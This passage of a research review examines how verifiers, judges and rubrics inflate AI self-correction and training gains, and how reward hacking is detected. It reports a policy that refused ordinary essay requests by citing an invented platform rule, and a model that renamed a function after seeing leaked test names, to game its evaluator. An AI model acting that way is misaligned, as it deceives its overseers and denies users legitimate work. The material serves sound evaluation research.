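Sonnet 4.6 gained 17 and 26 points when told only that its code had failed hidden tests. Yen and colleagues suggest that it can work out why the code failed. This is a real ability, and Qwen3 Coder Flash showed little sign of it, since 48% of its revised programs were exact copies of the previous attempt. But Sonnet 4.6 still relied on the hidden tests to identify which programs to revise. Asking it to recheck every program, including the correct ones, would show whether it could do without the test results.

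The scores in the last column are harder to trust because the feedback showed up to two failed tests with their expected outputs, and the same tests then scored the revised program. The models were instructed not to write code just for those cases, but only new tests could confirm that they had complied. Yen and colleagues found a leak and removed it before calculating these scores. In 15 of the original 100 problems, the tests called a function whose name was not in the prompt. On one of these, Sonnet 4.6 failed, saw the name in the feedback, renamed its function without changing the logic, and passed.

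*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested separately how much a model gains from seeing the grading criteria and from being told which ones its answer failed. Each of its 1,000 problems has a checklist of about ten items, and an answer passes only if it meets every item. When Gemini 2.5 Pro revised its answers over five turns without help, its pass rate rose from 29.5% to 31.3%. It reached 75.8% when it could see the checklist, and 94.7% when it was told which items it had failed. So the model could get roughly 70% of the gain from guided revision by seeing the criteria, without any verdict on its answer. Even the 75.8% may overstate the model's ability, because language models wrote most of the checklists from reference answers, and an item can reveal part of the answer. GPT-4.1 also supplied both the feedback and the final marks, so the model was told to follow any mistakes GPT-4.1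 made in marking.

### Models that check their own work

Newer reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, may catch their mistakes during that working even if they do poorly at self-correction afterwards. Lee, Kim and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 did much of its checking in the first turn and wrote about 70% less reasoning in later ones. Training can also improve checking. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that small models trained to verify solutions became much more accurate at judging their own.

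Agents, which act through a computer instead of only writing text, can also run their work and look at the result. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents on command-line tasks. They rebuilt the computer's state at the moment each agent first had a complete solution, then ran the official test, which the agents never saw. The agents' accuracy rose by 25 points on average between the first complete solution and the final one, and all ten improved by at least 14 points.

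The agents' checks were unreliable, though. The agents detected 61% of their wrong solutions and repaired 49% of those. When a check found no error, the solution was right only 52% of the time. The 25 points also include the benefit of extra work, because Luo and colleagues did not compare revision with fresh attempts that took as much work. An agent may also put less effort into a first draft that it can revise later. The result is still good evidence that agents can correct themselves without the answer key when they can test their work.

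Two obstacles help explain why this is harder without such tests. One is that an old mistake can mislead a model on its next attempt. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), models played the Game of 24 with a wrong draft in view, and the draft generally still hurt their reasoning after they had correctly labelled it as wrong. Some models partly recovered or beat their usual score, while GPT-OSS-20B remained much worse. A bare-notice arm therefore mixes the benefit of the notice with the harm of the old draft, which is one way a notice could do no better than a fresh start.

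The other obstacle is that a model tends to miss its own mistakes when it checks its answers. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models as verifiers of answers to questions about medical images. The odds that a verifier accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when it had produced the answer itself, after allowing for how lenient each verifier was and how plausible each model's errors were.

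### Selection by an imperfect evaluator

Outside mathematics, games and code, the evaluator in the repeated-sampling arm is usually a reward model or judge that makes mistakes. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measures how much such mistakes lower the score. A small model solved 20.9% of GSM8K problems with one answer per problem. With 32 answers per problem and a perfect verifier to choose among them, it solved 77.2%. When the experimenters reversed 10% of the verifier's verdicts at random, the score fell to 53.1%, and with 30% reversed it fell to 28.7%. A majority vote, which needs no verifier, scored 45.5%, much better than the verifier with 30% of its verdicts reversed. A verifier that checked only the format of the answers scored 21.3%, about the same as picking at random.

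More draws cannot make up for a verifier that accepts wrong answers. Suppose that the model draws answers to a question until the verifier accepts one. The chance that the accepted answer is right is

hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

and k does not appear in it. With h = 0.95 and f = 0.05, an accepted answer is right 83% of the time if the model gets the question right one time in five, but only 16% of the time if it gets it right one time in a hundred. Extra draws make it likelier that something will pass, not that what passes is right. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) describes this as a ceiling on accuracy. As *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) points out, an answer that passes only after many failures is also more likely to be a false positive, because the failures suggest that the question is hard for the model.

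A judge can be poor at picking the best answer to a prompt even when its scores correlate with reference scores across many answers, which is how developers often validate judges. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) reports results for GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 prompts with four candidate answers each. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but picking the answer it scored highest achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved. Much of the correlation arose because both sets of scores were higher for some prompts than for others, which doesn't help choose among answers to the same prompt. Within a prompt, the correlation was 0.27. GPT-5 also gave both answers the same score in two thirds of the pairs.

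Landesberg repeated the test with five other judges on 500 prompts.

| Judge | Correlation across all answers | Correlation within a prompt | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

The last two columns nearly match. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) gives a reason. In its simple model of best-of-N, a verifier's share of the possible gain equals its correlation with the truth, so a correlation of 0.5 brings half the gain. For Landesberg's judges, this holds only when the correlation is measured among answers to the same prompt. Asking GPT-5 to compare answers directly instead of scoring each raised its share of the possible gain from 21% to 61% when there were two answers, but with four answers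 and a fixed budget, direct comparison did worse than scoring.

A strong evaluator creates the opposite problem, because it may be solving the question instead of judging the answers. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) checks for this by also having the evaluator answer the question without seeing the candidates. On TempCompass, a test about short videos, Qwen3.5-27B generated eight answers to each question. A majority vote among them scored 79.2%, and letting Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 watch the video and choose scored 87.2%. Muse Spark scored about one point higher still when it answered alone, so the eight-point gain over the vote came from using a better model, and generating the candidates added compute without improving its score.

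On a harder set, Video-Holmes, the much weaker evaluator Phi-3.5 got 32.5% of the questions right by itself and 51.8% when it chose among Qwen's answers. The candidates helped it a lot, but a majority vote would have scored 58.9% without Phi-3.5. An evaluator's choices need to be compared with both its own answers and the vote, since the first comparison alone would have missed this problem and the second alone would have missed the one in the Muse Spark case. *Selecting or Solving?* also recommends counting a choice only if it was among the candidates, since an evaluator can ignore them all and give its own answer.

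### When the gain belongs to the system

A developer may reply that users care whether the answer is right, not which component deserves the credit. This is a good reply when users will have the evaluator too. Anyone can check a solution to the Game of 24 by doing the arithmetic, so 42% is a fair score for GPT-4 with a checking program and 25 tries. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* lists proof checkers, program execution and the rules of games among the few verifiers that are reliable, hard to exploit and take few resources to run.

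Such a system can also do more than select among existing candidates. Tomihari and Ichikawa (2026), in *LLM-as-an-Improver*, used a verifier's comments to write new candidates, and sometimes obtained a correct solution when every original candidate was wrong. Best-of-N cannot do that. However, the new candidates are extra attempts, so the arm without comments should have the same number of attempts.

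The reply fails when the evaluator is available only during the test. Someone with the answer key to CommonSenseQA doesn't need GPT-3.5 to answer the questions, and a user with a new question has no key. Grading criteria are an intermediate case. A client who can say exactly what a report must contain may get close to the 73.8% repair rate, while one who can say only that the report isn't good enough should expect the 34.4% rate.

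Even when the gain is legitimate, researchers have to say which evaluator they used. Sonnet 4.6 solved 81% of the MBPP Pro problems when it had up to five attempts and hidden tests rejected its failures. A user without such tests should not expect a rate that high. None of these arms can detect the influence of an evaluator used during training.

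## Rescoring a trained model with an independent evaluator

Removing a reward model after training doesn't show how it influenced the trained model, so a tester scores the same answers with both the evaluator that supplied the reward (the training score) and an independent evaluator that took no part in training (the reference score). If the training score has risen much more than the reference score, some of the gain may come from answers that score higher with the training evaluator without being better.

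### How training picks the worst answer

Suppose a model can answer a question in three ways. A judge scores each answer, giving 60% of the weight to quality and 40% to appeal unrelated to quality, such as a confident tone.

| Answer | Quality | Appeal | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The judge correctly ranks A above B. But it scores C, the worst answer, 0.02 points above A, so training that maximises the score will settle on C.

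The harm may not show at first. Suppose the untrained model gives answer A 30% of the time, B 65% and C 5%. Training multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score, and longer training makes that growth steeper.

| Stage of training | A | B | C | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 65% | 5% | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Early | 72% | 10% | 18% | 0.61 | 0.78 |
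| Later | 40% | 0% | 60% | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| End | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Early on, the model mostly replaces B with A, so score and quality rise together. Once B is gone, the score can rise only if C replaces A. From the early stage to the end, the score gains another 0.03 while quality falls by almost half. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation or reward hacking. Someone watching only the score would see it climb and level off, as in a successful training run.

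### The gold reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure this effect carefully in language models. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its scores "gold". They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model, then used the labels to train smaller reward models, or proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-N, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

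The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Two simple curves fitted the gold score R:

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants estimated from the data, and a larger β means more over-optimisation. The distance d, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's new and original probabilities. In the example above, the final model always gives C, which the original gave 5% of the time, so the KL divergence is log 20, or about 3.0, and d is about 1.7.

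For best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N. Its square root, d, is 2.4 for the best of 1,000 answers and 3.2 for the best of 60,000, so sixty times as many draws move the policy only about 30% further. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve using results up to N = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to 60,000, which is better evidence than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

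The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain falls back to zero at twice that distance, compared with about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning. The distances themselves are not comparable between methods, because reinforcement learning moves the policy much further for the same improvement.

Larger proxies and more training data reduced over-optimisation. A larger policy gained less from training but peaked at almost the same distance from the original model. The usual penalty for drifting from the original model worked like stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

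They also explain why a widening gap does not by itself mean that quality is falling. Suppose the proxy's score is quality plus independent random noise, both normally distributed. The share of any gain in the proxy's score that is real is then

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If the variances are equal, quality rises by half a point for every point on the proxy. Quality falls only if there is a systematic error, such as a reward model that has learned to favor longer answers and keeps rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

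*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fit methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's verdicts as the reference score. But Gao and colleagues point out that reward models are substantially correlated with one another, so a gold reward model may be a poor substitute for people. Their proxies also learned from the gold model's labels, and any errors the gold model made about human preferences counted as correct in the experiment.

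### Drawing the two curves

A developer can run the same test on a real training run:

1. Save checkpoints at regular intervals, including the untrained model, and set aside prompts that the training does not use.
2. Generate one set of answers from each checkpoint and give it to both evaluators, with the same instructions and criteria.
3. Plot the training score and the reference score against the training step.
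4. At each checkpoint, compute the gap, which is the training score minus the reference score.

Many evaluators now mark answers against a rubric, a list of criteria written for each prompt. The training reward is the share of criteria that the answer meets, usually weighted by importance. With a rubric, the tester can also compute the overclaim, which is the share of criteria that the training evaluator credits and the reference evaluator rejects, and the underclaim, which is the reverse. With equal weights, the gap between the two evaluators' scores is the overclaim minus the underclaim. If the overclaim is 20% and the underclaim is 15%, the gap is only 5 points, even though the evaluators disagree on 35% of the criteria.

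A strict reference evaluator will give lower scores than the training evaluator from the start, so the tester should look at how the gap between the two scores changes from the untrained model onwards. A reference score that falls while the training score rises is a stronger warning than one that rises more slowly. The natural checkpoint to keep is the one with the highest reference score. But that means the reference evaluator was used to select the model, so the published score should come from new prompts and preferably another evaluator.

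### A weak and a strong training verifier

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts. They trained the model twice in each subject, changing only the verifier that applied the rubric. The weak verifier was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, both from OpenAI. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 served as the reference.

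Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training verifier credited at that checkpoint but not at the previous one, and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. They call this share the exploitation rate.

| | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training (medicine / science) | 82.9% / 75.8% | 92.1% / 92.1% |
| New credits rejected by the panel, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
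| New credits rejected by the panel, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench score, best and last checkpoints | 0.293, then 0.277 | 0.319, then 0.316 |

With the weak verifier, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. Scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, followed the same pattern. The model trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The exploitation rate also rose in the two larger policies, which had 14 and 32 billion parameters. However, each setting had only one training run.

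The exploitation rate covers only new credits, so a rate of 65% means that the panel judged 65% of the credits the model was gaining at that point in training to be false, not 65% of its total score. The rate can rise because false credits become more common or because real improvements run out.

Mahmoud and colleagues also describe a warning sign that needs no reference evaluator. They showed the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and measured how likely it would have been to write them without seeing the rubric. In all four runs, this likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, whereas the weak verifier's score kept rising almost to the end.

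### When the rubric is the problem

Training with a stronger verifier did not fully solve the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the original model with the medical model trained using the strong verifier. The three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

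The rubrics help explain this. About 90% of their weight went to criteria that an answer could meet by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9% went to criteria that penalised unwanted content or checked whether a claim was true. During training, the model went from meeting 27.6% of the first kind to meeting 42.5%, but fell from 51.6% to 49.6% on the second. Its answers became nearly three times as long and contained more false claims.

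In the comparison without the rubric, however, the judges had instructions to pay special attention to factual errors and to prefer a short accurate answer to a longer one with several mistakes. This standard is sensible for medical advice, but it counts against a model that has learned to write long answers. With different instructions, the original model might have won less often.

If both evaluators used the same rubric, the two curves would not show this kind of failure, because neither evaluator would penalize flaws the rubric leaves out. A third score, from judges or people who see only the question and the answers, can reveal some of these flaws.

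### Judges with a planted bias

In most training runs, nobody knows which biases the judge has. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by planting known biases. In their testbed, CHERRL, one copy of Qwen3.5-27B scores an answer against the rubric. A second copy checks the answer for a chosen feature and adds 0.5 to the reward if it finds it. The first score serves as the reference because it is free of the planted bias, though it still has the model's other biases.

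They trained Qwen3-4B on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medicine. They planted four preferences on each dataset, one at a time: certain words, a particular format, a tone of blessing, and self-praise. The gap is 0.5 times the share of answers with the feature. They defined the start of hacking as the step when the gap had reached about 0.1, meaning about a fifth of the answers had the feature, and the feature had also become common among the highest-scoring answers.

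The policy learned to exploit the planted preference in six of the eight runs. Hacking began at step 68 for tone on HealthBench, at steps 91 and 116 for the words, at step 301 for format on VerInstruct, and at steps 460 and 478 for self-praise. Wang and colleagues suggest that a policy exploits a bias sooner if the favored feature already tends to occur in good answers. Early in training, the odds that an answer contained self-praise were only about half as high among good answers as among the rest, while the words and the tone were about equally common in both. Six runs are too few to establish this as a rule, but the late starts show that agreement between two curves at step 300 does not prove the judge is unbiased, since a policy may take longer than that to exploit a bias.

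The models were then evaluated on tests that were not part of their training. IFBench tests instruction-following, and Arena-Hard uses a language model to compare pairs of answers. The table leaves out the two runs without hacking.

| Preference planted in the judge | IFBench after VerInstruct training | Arena-Hard after VerInstruct training | HealthBench after HealthBench training | Arena-Hard after HealthBench training |
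|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 10.3 | 42.8 | 10.3 |
| None | 33.3 | 8.5 | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| Certain words | 27.3 | 9.5 | 44.4 | 10.5 |
| Format | 27.3 | 7.0 | | |
| Tone | | | 43.2 | 10.7 |
| Self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 | 36.1 | 8.5 |

On the tests closest to their training, all the models with a planted bias did worse than the model trained without one. Two of the HealthBench models still beat the untrained model, so hacking can reduce a real gain without eliminating it. Arena-Hard scores showed much less of the damage. The model that learned self-praise on VerInstruct scored 9.6 points lower than the cleanly trained one on IFBench but 2 points higher on Arena-Hard. Wang and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard's judge rewarded the self-praise. If so, a developer who used that judge as the reference would have approved the worst of the VerInstruct models.

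### Dropping part of the rubric

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used the two curves to test a remedy. They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the models' answers to prompts from other benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied only the reference score because it cost 20 times as much.

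In the ordinary medical run of the 8-billion-parameter model, the reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to 44 points. In science, the reference score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. The judges disagreed almost entirely in one direction. At step 600 in medicine, the overclaim was 41.5% and the underclaim was 2.5%.

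The remedy is to leave out a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. All answers to a prompt are marked on the same remaining criteria, so they stay comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary, is then rewarded only some of the time. The table gives the average reference score between steps 400 and 600.

| Model size and subject | Full rubric (%) | 30% dropped (%) | 50% dropped (%) |
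|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. It also did little for the peak score, which in the 8B medical runs was 31.2% with the full rubric and 31.5% with half of it dropped. A developer who can run a reference judge could get nearly the same medical result without dropout by keeping the checkpoint from step 240. Dropout is more useful to a developer who can't tell when to stop training.

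Rubrics often contain near-duplicate criteria, which make dropout less effective. If three criteria cover the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore tried dropping similar criteria together, which they call Block Dropout, and report further gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout.

The medical results are less secure than they look. Yang and colleagues ran ordinary 50% dropout twice on the 4B medical model and got 26.2% and 23.1%. The table above uses the first result, which is 3.0 points better than the full rubric. The second is 0.1 points worse. The comparison with Block Dropout uses the second result, which gives Block Dropout its largest gain, 2.8 points. In the other pair of runs, Block Dropout did 1.1 points worse than ordinary dropout. Because two identical runs differed by 3.1 points,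 it is hard to conclude much from gains of one or two points. The 8B model's gains of 6 to 7 points in science are more convincing, though nobody has repeated those runs.

### Can a fixed bias pull the curves apart?

Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in either judge cannot create or remove a divergence between the curves. This is correct for a constant offset. If a judge always scores 10 points too high, its curve moves up by 10 points and keeps its shape.

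Most known biases depend on a feature of the answer rather than shifting every score equally, so their effect on the average depends on how many answers have that feature. Suppose the true quality of a model's answers stays at 0.60 throughout training, but the share written to a template with headings and bullet points rises from 10% to 80%. The training judge adds 0.2 to such answers and the reference judge subtracts 0.2. The training score rises from 0.62 to 0.76, and the reference score falls from 0.58 to 0.44. Both changes come entirely from the wider use of the template, since the judges' rules and the quality of the answers stay the same, yet the curves look like a clear case of reward hacking.

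A bias shared by both judges can hide a decline in quality. Suppose both judges add 0.2 to the score of any response that uses the template, and the template spreads from 10% to 80% of responses while average quality falls from 0.60 to 0.50. Both judges' average scores then rise from 0.62 to 0.66.

Yang and colleagues concede in their limitations that their test fails if the bias varies with the kind of answer. They offer other evidence that the decline was real. By the end of the ordinary science run, every answer hit the length limit, and late answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. Dropout helped most with criteria about substance. For example, the share of comparison criteria met in science rose from 41.9% to 55.9% when half the rubric was dropped. This makes a real decline likely, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 also judged whether the answers met those criteria.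 A more direct check would be to have people grade a random sample of answers from the peak and the end without knowing which were which.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

A judge from the same family as the training judge is a poor reference. Models from one developer tend to learn from overlapping data and similar human preferences, and some learn from the outputs of others. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that when one model trains another, the reward has the same blind spots as the judge.

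Switching to another developer's model removes errors specific to the first model family, including any bias toward its own writing style, but not errors that most language models share, such as rewarding length. Faults in the rubric or marking instructions also remain if both judges receive the same ones.

Some mistakes seem to recur from judge to judge. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases in which the training verifier gave credit and the whole panel refused it. In 36% the answer met only part of the criterion, in 35% the verifier credited something the answer didn't say, and in 29% it accepted something only loosely related. The weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the three kinds occurred in almost the same proportions. The researchers conclude that the mistakes reflect limits of marking by rubric, not the weaknesses of a particular model.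 Since both verifiers came from OpenAI, the results can't rule out weaknesses that OpenAI's models share. GPT-4.1, which marked the HealthBench answers, is also an OpenAI model, so that check was less independent than it seems.

A unanimous panel is also less reliable when its judges share mistakes. If each of three judges wrongly rejects 5% of valid credits, all three will reject about 1 valid credit in 8,000 if their mistakes are independent, but 1 in 20 if their mistakes are the same. Mahmoud and colleagues treat their exploitation rates as lower bounds because the panel had to be unanimous, but this assumes that the unanimous rejections were right.

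They compared the panel with medical and science experts using macro-F1, which balances wrong acceptances against wrong rejections and has a maximum of 100.

| Evaluator | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak verifier) | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong verifier) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.9 | 81.3 |

The strong verifier matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, so the panel may have been wrong about some of the 15% to 28% of the strong verifier's new credits that it rejected. The evidence against the weak verifier is stronger, because that verifier also matched the experts less well.

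In a separate test, each panel member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria. The gap between 80 and 95 shows that judges from three companies can agree with one another more closely than they agree with people. It is not an error rate, because the two tests used different measures and different answers, and experts disagree among themselves. The experts marked answers from GPT-4 models. Nobody has checked how well the panel matches experts on answers from the policies trained in the study, which had spent hundreds of steps learning what a language model will accept.

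## Testing the gain on held-out benchmarks with fixed answers

Questions with known answers avoid the problem of judges that share mistakes. A program marks the answers, so a confident tone or tidy layout doesn't raise the score. In the earlier example, the judge's score for the model rose from 23% to 43% only because the judge accepted more wrong answers. A fixed-answer test would have given about 20% both times. Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions still raise scores, but by about the same amount for both versions of a model if both answer every question.

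### Three meanings of "held out"

Developers often say they tested a model on held-out data when only the questions were new. A fully held-out benchmark also keeps its scoring method out of training and selection.

| Test | What it removes | What can still raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| New questions, training judge | Memory of the training questions, and luck in choosing a checkpoint | Every bias of the training judge |
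| New questions, new judge | Biases peculiar to the training judge | Biases that both judges share |
| New questions, fixed answers | Judges' opinions | Leaked answers, and a better fit to the expected format |

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, show how much the first two tests can miss. They used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as a reference judge, trained smaller judges on its scores, and trained policies against the smaller judges. They then tested the policies on 1,000 new prompts. When the training judge scored answers without reasoning first, most policies eventually reached its top score of 9 on the new prompts, while the reference judge's scores rose and then fell. Testing on new prompts with only the training judge would not have revealed this decline. A SimpleQA experiment described in a later section has the same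 weakness because it kept its training judge.

Judges that reasoned before scoring only seemed to solve the problem. Policies trained against them did better and better with the reference judge too, but Liu and colleagues found refusals when they read the answers of a policy built on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. When asked for at least 350 words on the habits a person should change to become successful, it refused, cited an invented platform rule against writing essays, and added a note that the refusal was correct. It used the same strategy in all of the more than 100 examples they inspected.

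The reference judge was not independent, because the smaller judges had learned from both its reasoning and its scores. But the trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no role in training. On the creative writing prompts of Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 gave the policy 89.6%, compared with 89.2% for DeepSeek-R1 and 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. The policy scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, but another policy, trained against a judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 86.2% on them with similar tricks. A test with fixed answers would have given no credit for an invented rule, even if the policy defended it well.

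### Choosing the benchmarks before training

A benchmark can check a claim only if a model needs the claimed ability to get the answers right. IFEval suits a claim about following instructions, because a program can check whether an answer obeys them. It would be weak evidence for a claim that a model gives better medical advice. Multiple-choice medical questions would be better evidence, though they test knowledge and not whether the model asks a patient for missing details. The untrained model should also score well away from both 0% and 100%, so that the score has room to rise or fall.

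The scoring method needs checking too. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train an assistant from the same base model, then tested the assistants on 20 benchmarks. Nine of these used a judge, including Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions have known answers. A judge that only compares an answer with a key has much less room for taste than one that chooses between two essays, but its errors can still depend on how the answer looks.

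Huang and colleagues told the agents that the final tests would use unseen data, and named no benchmark as a target. They chose the benchmarks before the first stage of training ended. Choosing them before training starts is safer, because early results cannot then influence the choice. Developers should also set the prompts, the length limit and the answer-extraction program in advance, and test at least one ability that the training might damage. Questions newer than the training data are better, since contamination can raise a score even when no judge does the scoring.

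The report should include results on all the chosen benchmarks. A developer who tried 20 independent benchmarks would have about a 40% chance of a significant gain on at least one, even if training changed nothing. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing models, reanalysed a public comparison and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

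### What preference training changed

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) carried out the main early study of whether judges' preferences match fixed-answer scores. They combined 19 existing benchmarks into SOS-Bench, which has 152,380 test items on world knowledge, instruction-following and safety, all with known answers. They used it to compare training methods for Llama 3 8B.

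Each model first learned to imitate example answers from one of several datasets. It then went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The pairs came from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 supplied the preferences. The Arena-Hard questions were new, but the judge was also a GPT-4 model, closely related to the one that supplied those preferences. The table gives each score before and after DPO.

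| Dataset for the first stage | World knowledge | Instruction-following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

The judge's score more than doubled for two of the models, while scores for world knowledge fell in all three by more than the margin of error, which was 0.5 points for each score. The Magpie model's 5-point gain in safety was also well beyond chance. The instruction-following results are less informative because that part of SOS-Bench has only about 740 questions, which leaves a margin of error of about 3.5 points on each score and 5 points on the difference between two scores. The test could easily have missed a real improvement of 3 points.

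Feuer and colleagues also tried four alternatives to DPO on the UltraChat model. The judge's score rose with every method, to between 10.6 and 15.7, but none beat the starting model on all three fixed-answer measures. The size of the increase is uncertain because the paper gives the starting model's Arena-Hard score as 9.2 in one table and 4.4 in another.

To find out what the judge was rewarding, they took the Magpie model's answers after DPO, made one kind of change at a time to all of them, and had GPT-4o-mini judge the results.

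| Change to every answer | Share of the judge's score lost |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Shortened as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone, with instructions to keep the facts | 96% |

These changes are not equally severe. One wrong fact leaves most of a long answer intact, whereas sarcasm can affect every sentence, and shortening may remove useful explanation. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a judge weighs sarcasm seven times as heavily as an equally severe factual error. But a model that made an important mistake in every answer would have kept 87% of its score, so training against such a judge only weakly rewards factual accuracy.

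### Do benchmarks and preferences agree?

Feuer and colleagues also compared the scores of eight leading models on four public leaderboards. Scores on LiveBench and HELM, which use known answers, had a correlation of 0.94. Scores on the two preference-based leaderboards, Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena (where people vote), had a correlation of 0.81. Correlations between the two kinds of leaderboard were lower, from 0.40 for HELM and Arena-Hard to 0.68 for HELM and Chatbot Arena. This suggests that preferences and fixed answers measure different things, but estimates from only eight models are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.86 for the correlation of 0.40, and from 0.25 to 0.96 for the correlation of 0.81.

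Later studies disagree about how closely judges' rankings match people's. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.905 between Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena for 23 models, with the human votes adjusted for style. Averaging the Arena-Hard ranking with the ranking from IFEval raised this to 0.946, so the fixed-answer test picked up something that people valued and the judge missed. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) reports weaker agreement, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.48. At that level, the judge and the voters put about 74% of pairs of models in the same order, compared with the roughly 87% that usually goes with a rank correlation of 0.905.

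The finding about style has held up better. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) tested four general-purpose judges on research ideas and found that they were sensitive to style and poor at telling good substance from bad.

There is also evidence that human preferences usually correlate with fixed-answer scores. Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, found that most of the 160 benchmarks they tested correlated strongly with the preferences of more than 2,000 people. The correlation was negative for safety and resistance to dishonest prompts. However, the comparison covered only four Llama 2 chat models, which differed mainly in size. Larger models tend to do better at most things, so two tests can correlate across sizes without measuring the same ability.

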